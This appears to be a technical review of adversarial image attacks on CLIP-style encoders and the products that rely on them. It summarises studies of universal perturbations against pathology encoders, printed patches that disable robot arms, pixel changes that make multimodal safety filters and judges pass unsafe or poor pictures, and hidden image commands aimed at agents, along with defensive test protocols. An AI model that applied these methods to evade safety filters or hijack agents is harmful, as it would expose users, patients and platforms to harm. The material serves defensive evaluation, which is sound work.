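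The argument holds only if the attacker doesn't know or guess the defence, gets no responses from the product, and has little reason to keep trying. An upload filter usually fails the second condition because users can see whether their picture was accepted, which is enough information for a query attack.

The defence is also easier to guess because the code and recommended settings for TTC, MAC and ReACT-CLIP are public. An attacker can run several of these defences on a public CLIP model and look for a picture that beats them all. Secrecy helps more when a team changes the published settings, but only until an employee or supplier reveals the new ones.

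### The minimum test

A team should give a test-time defence credit only for the accuracy that survives all of these steps:

1. Measure clean accuracy with the defence switched on, for each dataset and with the settings planned for release. The settings must not depend on knowing the attack's strength.
2. Attack the bare model first, and confirm that the attack works there. Alter only pictures that the bare model classifies correctly.
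3. Attack the complete system, including the detector and the repair. Replace steps that block gradients with smooth approximations, average over random choices until more averaging stops helping, and try several weights for evading the detector.
4. Run an attack that uses only the system's answers. If it does more damage than the gradient attack, the gradient attack is broken.
5. Repeat the attacks at several budgets, and count a picture as a failure at a given budget if any attack at that budget or below succeeds. Include the unaltered picture among the attempts.
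6. If the defence is random and users can retry, submit each picture as many times as a user could, and count one success for the attacker as a failure.

Teams should compare a run-time defence with a hardened encoder that has the same clean accuracy, uses the same compute and faces an equally thorough attack. A defence that fails this comparison may still be worth running against adversarial images prepared in advance, but the team should then assess the product's risk from attackers who know about the defence as if it were absent.

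## Deployments in which failures cost most

Attackers have more reason to study the defences of some products than those of a photo album. They may want a scan misread, a robot stopped or a banned picture published. Medical imaging, robots and vehicles, content filters, and software agents and judges all give them such a motive, and mistakes there can be expensive or hard to undo. These settings differ in how an altered input reaches the model and in what would catch a wrong output.

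Nearly all the numbers below come from simulators, laboratory classifiers and research robots. They measure an attack's effect on a model, but a deployed product may have checks that these tests leave out.

### Medical imaging

Pathology software cuts the scan of a tissue slide into small tiles. An encoder trained on such slides turns each tile into an embedding, and a classifier uses the embedding to identify the tissue or disease. UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath are public encoders of this kind. Other products use BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, or an assistant that describes scans.

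The people with the most to gain from altering a medical scan are those whose payment depends on the diagnosis, such as a clinic that bills for treatment or a patient with an insurance claim. Someone might also want to harm a particular patient. The attacker would have to get the altered image in through the hospital's network or picture archive, or through a service that accepts scans from outside. An insider could swap one patient's scan for another's without any machine learning, so altering pixels is worth the trouble mainly when the image must still look right to a doctor.

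Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, looked for a single pattern δ that would damage any tile. They chose it to minimise the average of

cos( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where f is the encoder and x a clean tile. Every value of δ had to lie within 20 brightness levels of zero. Making a pattern from 900 tiles took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

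The attack pattern was made using UNI2-h and added to 7,180 tiles from 50 patients whose data had not been used in training. A linear classifier sorted the tiles into nine tissue classes. With UNI2-h, its accuracy fell to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell with encoders that had not been used to make the pattern, from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath.

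Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect. This control is weaker than it looks because many of the pattern's values are at the limit of 20, while evenly distributed noise has a typical size of about 11.5. Noise made only of +20 and −20 would have been a fairer comparison, but the gap in effect is too wide for the difference in size to explain much of it. All seven encoders were pathology encoders, so the experiment can't distinguish a weakness they share from the ordinary fragility of neural networks.

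The pattern did less damage on tumour images from another collection, where it lowered accuracy by about 20%. An attacker who has the exact tile can do far more damage. Patterns fitted to individual tiles reduced accuracy on those tiles from 97.4% to zero, but left it at 95% on other tiles.

These results are for single tiles. A diagnosis usually combines the embeddings of many tiles, and Wang and colleagues expect products that do this to be vulnerable too, but they didn't test one. The attack pattern also contains a grid that lines up with the squares the encoders cut their input into. A hospital's software may cut its tiles at positions the attacker doesn't know, which could weaken the attack.

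In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tried to change the diagnosis given by assistants that describe scans, without altering the diseased area. They located that area with MedSAM, a medical version of Segment Anything. They then altered only the background, so that four CLIP encoders would give it nearly the same embedding as a white picture with a false diagnosis written on it. Another loss term drew the model's attention towards the background.

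They used 1,000 X-rays, skin photographs and other medical images. A language model scored the answers, rewarding wrong but plausible findings and penalising answers that got the type of scan wrong. These are the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the six models they attacked:

| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL (open, general) | MedVLM-R1 (open, medical) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
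| 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The table needs a row for unaltered scans, because these models also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. With Gemini, doubling the smallest budget did not change the score, and the attack still scored 0.26 with one part removed. Ordinary errors could therefore account for much of the 0.48. The effect on Qwen is clearer because its score rises steadily with the budget.

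Medical training did not reliably protect models. MedVLM-R1 was the most resistant, but BioMedLlama-Vision, another medical model, scored 0.68 in the main test, not far below the 0.75 and 0.79 of two general models.

The hospital could easily counter an attack confined to the background by running MedSAM itself and blanking everything outside the area of interest before the assistant gets the picture. An attacker who expected this would have to alter the diseased area, where a radiologist is looking.

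Medical versions of Segment Anything may also be vulnerable. Developers fine-tune them from the public model, and the attack by Xia and colleagues described earlier can mislead fine-tuned versions using only that public model. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) studies a related model, CLIPSeg, which outlines structures using CLIP's encoders. The paper cites earlier research that found networks for medical images more vulnerable than those for ordinary photographs.

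Medical teams can't assume that a general-purpose defence will work on their images. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, hardened CLIP encoders did no better than guessing on tissue slides. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests a run-time defence on BiomedCLIP, using breast ultrasound, brain scans, knee X-rays and three other datasets. The defended model's accuracy under attack would be useful in a safety assessment only if the attack took the defence into account.

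A doctor usually looks at the same image before a model's wrong output can affect a patient, and there is often a further test. These checks are weakest where software decides which scans a doctor reads first, or clears normal-looking scans without a human reader. A missed tumour may not get the second look that a false alarm normally does.

### Robots and vehicles

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes the usual design, in which an image encoder feeds a language model and an "action head" turns the language model's output into motion. Developers usually build these systems by fine-tuning a public vision-language model. OpenVLA and UniVLA, for example, are built on Prismatic, and π0.5 is built on Google's PaliGemma.

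A saboteur, a competitor or a prankster could stop such a robot without touching its network. They can't alter the camera's pixels, but they can leave something in its view, such as a sticker, a poster or a table mat. The limit on such a patch is its area, and its colours can be anything. To survive a change of angle or light, the patch p has to work on average over many simulated views:

maximise over p the average over t of L( f( t(x, p) ) )

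Here t places the patch in the picture x with a random position, rotation and size, f is the robot's model, and L is the loss. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, for instance, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) rotated the patch by up to 30 degrees, changed its size by up to 10%, and slightly varied the perspective and lighting.

#### Does the robot inherit the weakness?

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, gave the attacker only the public model from which the robot's model descends. They made patches that cover 5% of the picture, put them in random places and counted completed tasks in LIBERO, a simulator of household chores:

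| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Plain grey | 48.2% | 74.4% | 94.4% |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 67.6% | 94.6% |
| Made on PaliGemma | 48.7% | | 93.6% |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5 | 43.8% | | |
| Made on Prismatic | 33.2% | 46.0% | |

This is better evidence of inheritance than most image studies provide, because it includes noise patches and patches from other models. The patch from OpenVLA's ancestor did the most damage to OpenVLA. The patch from LLaVA-1.5, which shares only a language model with OpenVLA, did less, and the patch from PaliGemma did no more than noise.

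More than half of the loss would have occurred with any patch, though. A patch of random noise accounts for 20 of the 36 points that OpenVLA lost and 26 of the 47 that UniVLA lost. A plain grey square makes both models fail about one additional task in every five, which is a problem even without an attacker.

The attack on π0.5 failed. Pang and colleagues suggest two reasons: the model's training changed much of PaliGemma, and its action head refines each movement in many small steps, which smooths out disturbances. The second reason looks doubtful, since the older π0 also refines its movements in steps and is easy to disrupt with other patches.

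One of those patches comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They made a 25 cm square patch on a model called FastWAM and tried it on four others, again in LIBERO, with 400 trials per condition. The "elsewhere" column gives the most damaging of three fixed spots on the table:

| Robot model | No patch | Random patch under the object | Attack patch elsewhere | Attack patch under the object |
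|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 76.0% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 75.3% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 24.3% |

The position of the patch matters about as much as its content. An attacker who can slip the patch under the object the robot is about to grasp does far more damage than one who can only reach the edge of the table. The same patch also works under a different object. When Liu and colleagues moved it under the second of two objects in a task, the robot succeeded in only 10 of 300 trials, and in 87% of the failures it had already handled the first object correctly.

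#### Printed patches on real arms

A simulator draws the patch perfectly, while a printer shifts its colours and a real camera adds glare and blur. Several teams have therefore attacked physical robots. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition on a PiPER arm, varied the camera's viewpoint and distance, and measured an average success of 23% with their patch in view. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, report that a patch significantly lowers success on real robots even when the attacker sees only the start of the robot's movement and has to fix the patch from that. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) used the two-armed Aloha robot with π0 and RDT, another public model, with these results:

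| Test | Success without the attack | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha with π0, two tasks | 76% and 72% | 36% and 35% |
| Aloha with RDT, two tasks | 55% and 65% | 23% and 28% |

Printed patches clearly reduce the success rate of research robots. An ordinary poster in the same place would probably reduce it somewhat too, as meaningless patches did in simulation, so the attack's design may not explain the whole drop. Even without a patch, the Aloha robot failed between a quarter and almost half of its tasks, which would hardly be acceptable in a commercial product.

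Using more than one camera helps a little. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, an adversarial object that only one camera could see still lowered success by 14% to 19%. Attacks can also use solid objects instead of flat prints. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that cubes and cylinders covered with adversarial textures misled a real robot. It also tests them in dim and bright light and with 40% to 70% of the object hidden.

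Making a robot do something specific is harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested a printed wall patch meant to make a robot arm take a watch when told to pick up a toy bee. The arm took the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an earlier method. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 30% to 75%, and the difference between the methods could be chance. The attack also transferred badly, succeeding at most 12% of the time on variants of the model used to make the patch.

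#### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Most adversarial patches look like coloured static, which a person in the room might notice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to keep the patch looking like an ordinary picture. The attacker doesn't need the weights of the robot's model, only the movements it outputs for each test image.

In simulation, OpenVLA failed 86% of its tasks with an adversarial patch in view, compared with 39.5% with an ordinary picture and 23.5% with neither. The figures for "physical" patches also come from the simulator. "Physical" here means that the patch was made using a model trained on recordings of real robots. In a demonstration on a real Franka arm, the arm froze while the printed patch was in view, resumed when the patch was removed and froze again when it was put back.

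Each patch took about 205,000 queries to make. In one test, using a sixteenth as many queries reduced the failure rate from 100% to 49%. A company that runs its model as an online service could notice so many requests, but someone who buys the robot can query it in private. The patches made by Pang and colleagues need no queries, so monitoring requests would not reveal them.

#### From a failed task to harm

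All these figures measure failed tasks, so a robot that drops a slice of bread counts the same as one that swings its arm into a person. Whether a failure injures someone depends mostly on ordinary machine safety measures, such as limits on speed and force, fences, an emergency stop, and sensors that halt the arm without using the attacked model. These work whatever caused the wrong movement. They help less when a robot works next to people or handles something dangerous, because even a slow mistake can then hurt someone.

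Hardening the encoder also helps. Zhang and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to produce nearly the same embeddings for patched images as for clean ones, and to keep the action head's attention on the same parts of the scene. With the patch in view, the PiPER arm's success rate rose from 23% to 65%. However, they used the same patch for both measurements, and a fair test needs a new patch made against the hardened encoder.

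Vehicles are harder to attack than robots, but an accident does more harm. In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier label it a speed-limit sign, even in video from a moving car. That classifier was a small network built only for signs, so the result doesn't show how a foundation model would perform. The robot trials don't settle the question for cars either. A patch on a table or a wall stays close to the camera, while a car passes a sign within seconds, from a changing distance and in any weather, and may check it against a map or other sensors. The maker of a driving assistant built on a public encoder has to print the patches and drive past them on a closed track, with an ordinary poster as a control. Until then, it can't rely on the driver to prevent an accident, because at speed there may be too little time to react.

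### Content filters and detectors of AI-made images

Uploaders are better placed than any other attacker discussed here because they control every pixel, can often see whether the filter accepted the picture, and can try again. Attackers range from spammers to people who spread violent or sexual material, and they benefit as soon as one copy gets through.

According to NIST, real attackers have already defeated a commercial phishing-page detector simply by cropping and blurring images.

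Platforms can use a multimodal model to judge whether a picture breaks the rules, or a classifier fine-tuned from one. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, attacked both kinds in June 2026. Their attack takes an unsafe picture and the description of some harmless scene, and turns the description into yes/no questions. It then changes the picture, within 8/255, to lower

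−average of log P( "Yes" | picture, question ) + λ · ‖h − h_high‖²

The first part makes the model more likely to confirm that the harmless scene is there. The second part is the distance between h, the model's internal state just before it gives its score, and h_high, the average of that state for pictures with high scores. λ sets the balance between the two parts. In practice, the attack averages this distance over several scoring prompts.

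The table gives safety scores out of 100 for 750 unsafe pictures, so a good filter should score low:

| Filter | Unaltered | Random noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, short prompt | 27.9 | 33.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, detailed policy | 11.2 | 11.3 | 54.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, short prompt | 78.1 | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| PerspectiveVision, fine-tuned from LLaVA | 26.5 | 29.5 | 60.7 |
| LLaVA-Reward, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL | 34.8 | 36.7 | 61.7 |

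The attacker had the weights of the models in the first three rows. For the two specialised filters, Wang and colleagues prepared the pictures on the underlying general model, and the attack still worked on the versions fine-tuned for safety. PerspectiveVision's figures appear to be the share of pictures it passed as safe, since they correspond to whole numbers of pictures, 199 of 750 before the attack and 455 after.

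The filters may inherit this weakness from their image encoders. An older attack that works through public models such as CLIP raised PerspectiveVision's figure to 52.1 but LLaVA-Reward's only to 37.3, about the same as random noise did. PerspectiveVision is built on LLaVA, which contains CLIP's image encoder, while LLaVA-Reward is built on Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own.

LLaVA-1.5 with a short prompt gave unsafe pictures an average score of 78 before any attack, so a small increase under attack isn't evidence that such a filter is safe. Keeping the prompt's wording secret wouldn't help much, since the attack worked with several prompts it hadn't used.

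Upload limits help against attackers who learn from the filter's answers. NIST says a typical query attack takes up to about 1,000 attempts, which would take one account more than three months at ten uploads a day. Limits help less against pictures prepared in advance, because a few uploads may be enough. If an attacker makes five independent attempts, each picture must have no more than about a 2% chance of passing to keep the chance that at least one passes below 10%. Attackers can also open new accounts easily, so the filter should count near-identical pictures across accounts as attempts by one person.

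Attackers may want a detector of AI-made images to pass a fake as a photograph, or to label a genuine, embarrassing photograph a fake. A common detector design puts a small classifier on a frozen public encoder such as CLIP. Pulfer and colleagues defeated a classifier of this design almost completely by attacking only the encoder. That classifier recognised everyday objects, and telling real pictures from generated ones may depend on other features. A team with such a detector should still assume that it fails in the same way until its own test shows otherwise.

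If the filter misses a picture, users can report it and human moderators can take it down, but they can't recall the copies. For detectors, the better safeguard is evidence from outside the image, such as the original file, other photographs of the same event or a signed record of where the picture came from.

### Software agents

An agent looks at a web page or a screen and then clicks, types or calls other software. It usually has a multimodal assistant at its core, so the attacks that carry over to closed assistants are also relevant to agents. A seller might want a shopping agent to choose its product, and a thief might want an agent to send money or files. The altered picture can arrive as a product photo, an advertisement or an email attachment. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because agents routinely load pictures from strangers.

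*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes attacks in which an image or recording carries hidden instructions that the model treats as commands. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies it tabulates, 58 involve images or video, and 14 aim mainly to take control of what the model does. Thirty-six of the 65 assume an attacker with no access to the model's internals, and 16 assume full access.

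How much an attacker can achieve depends on whether the weights of the agent's model are public. Schlarmann and colleagues, who had LLaVA's weights, could make the model output an exact command to an email program from an almost unchanged picture. Against closed models, the strongest pixel attacks usually convey the main subject of another picture but rarely its details. A hidden command that must be reproduced exactly is therefore much less likely to work on a closed agent than a picture that makes a cheap watch look like an expensive one.

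These results come from photographs and can't be carried over to the text-heavy screens that agents mostly look at. Attackers may not need to alter pixels there anyway, because someone who can put a picture on a page can often add words in or beside it, which is easier. The main advantage of altered pixels is that they are harder to notice. An attacker can also subscribe to the same agent and test a picture privately before posting it.

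A team should treat everything the agent sees on a page as untrusted and limit what the agent may do in response to it. If the user must approve each payment, a successful attack results in an unexpected approval request rather than a payment. This works as long as the request shows the actual recipient and amount, taken from the payment system rather than the agent's own description, and users don't approve everything out of habit.

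### Automated judges

Developers also use multimodal models to grade pictures, for example to rank image generators or to supply the reward when training one. The person submitting the picture wants a high grade and controls every pixel. The June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues also covers this case, using 750 generated pictures and their text prompts.

VQAScore, one of its six scoring methods, asks the model whether the picture shows what the prompt describes and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. VIEScore asks for a written rating. These are average scores out of 100, again with changes of up to 8/255:

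| Judge | Method | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion weights (source of the attack) | VQAScore | 63.0 | 98.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | VQAScore | 67.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights (source of the attack) | VIEScore | 82.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion weights | VIEScore | 87.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5 | VIEScore | 78.5 | 78.8 |

Attacks built on a small open model also raise the scores given by a larger version of that model, so running a bigger version of a public judge is a poor defence. The attack had practically no effect on GPT-5, although the study counts it as a success. GPT-5's scores rose by 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points across three scoring methods, while random noise alone moved Qwen's by up to 0.8. Other attacks fool closed models when they describe pictures, so this result doesn't show that closed models are safe judges in general.

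A falsified ranking mostly harms finances and reputation, and the organiser can correct the ranking later. Using the judge's score as a training reward is riskier, because the inflated scores shape the next model and nobody may look at the individual pictures. The weak transfer to GPT-5 suggests grading a sample with a second judge from an unrelated model family and having a human review any pictures the two judges score very differently.

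## Deciding whether a product is safe enough to release

Robust accuracy can't settle a release decision by itself. A filter that lets through 20% of attacked pictures may be tolerable on a site where users report what they see, while the same rate would rule out software that clears medical scans without a human reader. The team also has to know who can reach the product and what happens after a mistake:

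| Question | Favours release | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker control the input? | Only the operator's own staff supply images | Strangers upload images, or the product loads them from the web |
| Can they identify the encoder? | The encoder is private or heavily retrained | The product uses a public encoder unchanged |
| Can they retry? | They get few tries and see no result | They get many tries and see each answer |
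| How bad is one failure? | Someone can undo it | It injures someone or moves money for good |
| Does anyone check the output? | A person or separate system checks it first | It takes effect at once |
| How many products would fail together? | Each needs its own attack | One picture defeats them all |

Most teams should assume that an attacker can identify the encoder, because there are few likely candidates. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes CLIP-style encoders as the most common choice and notes that many later models use SigLIP. Some products contain a descendant of CLIP under another name. For example, *Scope* (2025) reports that the Qwen-VL assistants start from a CLIP encoder. An attacker who is unsure which encoder a product uses can prepare a picture on several at once, as the attacks on closed assistants do.

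### Products that fail together

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) discusses homogenisation, in which many products share the same model and therefore its faults. It compares such a fault to a defective part used in many cars or aeroplanes.

Suppose ten filters each pass 10% of attacked pictures. An attacked picture then gets past one filter on average, whether or not the filters fail independently. But the chance that it gets past all ten is one in ten billion if they fail independently, and one in ten if they share an encoder and always fail on the same pictures. Sharing an encoder also helps the attacker, because a picture altered to get past one filter can then get past all ten.

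Real products fall between these extremes. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that homogenisation "is not inevitable" and called for research on whether models adapted from the same source would fail uniformly. A follow-up, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), found that sharing training data appears to make outcomes more alike, though it studied ordinary errors rather than attacks. In attack experiments, Hu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues showed that one altered picture can damage many products. Their experiments also showed that unrelated networks share part of the weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may have common vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways.

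How much of a common failure can be attributed to a shared encoder depends on the baseline. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that saying models agree "too much" means little without a baseline for how much agreement to expect. In a product test, an attack crafted on an unrelated encoder provides that baseline.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the worry about everyone using the same system is overstated. It points out that in decisions such as hiring and lending, a single system combining many algorithms can do at least as well as the separate algorithms. That may be right for ordinary errors, but it is less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker would need to defeat only one system to affect everyone who uses it.

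Nobody has published the share of products that contain each encoder, so downloads are the best available substitute. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. CLIP's ViT-L/14 ranked fourth among 851,000 models, with 2.1% of downloads. The ranking counts only downloads within a year of a model's release, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is using.

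This filter matters because raw download counts can change sharply without a similar change in the number of products using a model. Hugging Face listed 28.8 million downloads for the same CLIP model in April 2026, almost twelve times as many as for the next model on its list of CLIP variants. By August, OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP showed 6.4 million for the previous month. It is very unlikely that the number of products using CLIP fell by three quarters in those four months.

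Hugging Face (2026) states that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, a widely quoted figure that also looks wrong. In Longpre and colleagues' study, 49.6% is the combined share of the 2,875 models that reached the top 200 in any week over five years. Downloads are therefore less concentrated than Hugging Face reports.

Longpre and colleagues also found that image encoders' share of downloads fell from 14.8% in 2023 to 6.6% in 2025. Products may not have stopped using them, because a multimodal assistant includes an encoder but its download is counted in another category. The figures show that CLIP is among the first encoders an attacker would try, but a regulator can't use them to work out how many products would fail on the same day. A company can at least find out which encoders its own products and its backup suppliers use.

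### What a run of failed attacks proves

Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attack failed in all 150 attempts against assistants with the best hardened encoders. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of 150 failures is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or about 2%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only success rates above about 2%.

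A rate of 2% is high if an attacker can keep trying. With 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The same arithmetic run backwards gives the number of attempts that must all fail before a team can promise anything better:

| Tries the attacker gets | Failed attempts needed to keep the risk below 10% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 299 |
| 10 | 285 | 2,981 |
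| 50 | 1,422 | 14,904 |

Few teams can run a 10,000-step attack 14,904 times. Limiting the attacker to ten tries reduces the testing required by a factor of five, and often takes fewer resources than running more tests.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but neither the tester's nor the attacker's are. The 150 attempts used only six target sentences. If success depended entirely on the sentence, the test would amount to six trials, and six failed attacks would rule out only success rates above 39%. The true figure is probably much closer to 2%, but the team can make its test more informative by varying the pictures and targets instead of repeating a few.

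Suppose an attack on a product without randomness always works on 2% of pictures and never on the rest. An attacker who uploads one picture 50 times has a 2% chance of success, while one who uploads 50 different pictures has a 64% chance. An attacker who can find out beforehand which pictures work, by practising on a public copy of the model, needs only one upload. Once a picture works, the attacker can reuse it and share it with others.

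The 2% limit also applies only to the attack that was run, at its budget and number of steps. With a budget of 16/255, similar attacks mostly succeeded against one such assistant. The field's history suggests that attacks nobody has tried yet could also succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and got around seven of them.

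Choosing the strongest known attack is difficult. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that each new attack appears to beat earlier ones because its inventors use their own settings and a different number of calls to the model. A team should compare a few attacks on its own product, giving each the same computing time, and use the one that does the most damage.

### The objection that real attackers don't work this way

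Many security practitioners doubt that any of this testing addresses their problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody can see. Illegal streamers of pay-per-view boxing crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind visible changes. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

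Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a classifier can resist attacks within a small pixel budget and still fail on other simple changes. They took a handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood many attacks within its budget and drew a line across each picture at a random angle. The digits remained readable, but it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

Hardening can help an attacker who is free to choose any picture, because hardened encoders usually get more unaltered pictures wrong and the attacker can keep submitting them until one fools the model. Gilmer and colleagues cite one hardened classifier that was worth using only if at least 7.1% of its inputs were attacks of the kind it was trained to resist.

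In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers succeed with simple tactics, so companies have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a commercial detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and when they looked more closely at some of the rest, they found decades-old tricks.

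Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in which the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the attack with the fewest queries may have taken the most human effort. Query counts in research papers can also mislead. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query attacks do worse against real cloud services than the literature suggests, because of common mistakes in the experiments.

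The objection that real attackers don't compute gradients is a good reason to test simple tricks first, but it doesn't justify skipping gradient-based attacks. Incident databases are a poor place to look for invisible attacks because victims can't report what they don't notice. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

An attacker can also reuse an attack that someone else has already computed, such as Huang and colleagues' universal perturbations, which are public. If no ready-made attack exists, the attacker can use random search instead of gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes.

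One of Gilmer's co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of the paper. He argued that the number of errors a model has rarely matters for security, and that it matters more whether the errors are easy to find, are shared by many models and work every time. Attacks on public encoders do well on at least the first two criteria.

The objection undermines good results much more than bad ones. An attacker with more freedom can still make every change that fits within 4/255, so a model that fails at that budget is also weak against that attacker. A model that passes may still fail when someone draws a line across the picture.

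Which side is right depends on the product. In network intrusion detection, outsiders can't see the model's gradients or outputs, and they can't change traffic data freely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a fair case that gradient attacks are impractical there. The objection also applies to spam, malware and road signs, because attackers can build an input from scratch or use crude force.

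Small changes to an image are a more realistic threat when the image must still look normal to a person and the encoder is public. Examples are a scan that a doctor will also read and a product photo that both shoppers and a software agent will see. Upload filters face attackers who need the image to look normal and attackers who don't. Teams running these filters should first test crops, borders, drawn lines, printed words and photographs of screens, then run the optimised attacks.

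### What the law and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Paragraph 5 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue and calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to them. Paragraph 4 uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. A supplier's statement about robustness under the Act may therefore refer to this resilience rather than to resistance to attacks.

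The EU AI Act's article on robustness and cybersecurity does not specify an attack, an attack budget or a minimum score. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the standards and measurement methods that should supply the missing details.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains.

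A medical imaging product would normally come under the later date, while an ordinary shopping agent may fall outside both groups. A team releasing a product before these dates has to set its own threshold. Even after the dates pass, meeting a legal standard won't prove that a product can withstand a particular attacker.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives developers and assessors a common vocabulary but does not set a pass mark. According to the OECD's 2026 entry on the report, its taxonomy covers the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

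Those headings are a useful template for a test record. For an upload filter, the attacker's goal might be to publish a banned picture. Their capability might be full control of the pixels and ten uploads a day, and their knowledge might include the public encoder but not the classifier on top of it. A supplier who reports only "95% robust" leaves out all of this information.

### Choosing what to do

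If the test results are not good enough, restricting the inputs is usually the cheapest remedy. This suits products whose honest users need little freedom in what they submit, such as a hospital system that can accept scans only from its own machines. A product that must accept strangers' pictures can't restrict them much. Limiting retries also helps. If each independent try has a 2% chance of success, cutting an attacker's tries from 50 to five lowers the chance that at least one works from 64% to about 10%. Retry limits help less if attackers can open new accounts or practise elsewhere.

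An independent check is the better choice when the output can be briefly delayed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, argues that a series of checks protects only if they are unlikely to fail in the same place, and that checks based on the same model share its blind spots. So a second CLIP classifier is a poor check on the first.

Suppose one filter passes 20% of attacked pictures and another passes 10%. If they fail independently, 2% of the pictures get past both. But if the second filter passes 45% of the pictures that get past the first, 9% get past both, which is only slightly better than using the second filter alone. The team should therefore test the second filter on pictures that have already got past the first, and then attack both together.

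The check doesn't have to use machine learning. Altering an image's pixels has no effect on a payment limit or a force sensor. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam system, which combines machine learning with ordinary techniques in several layers. The early layers are meant to stop bulk attempts, and the delay before the final decision makes it harder for spammers to learn from the result.

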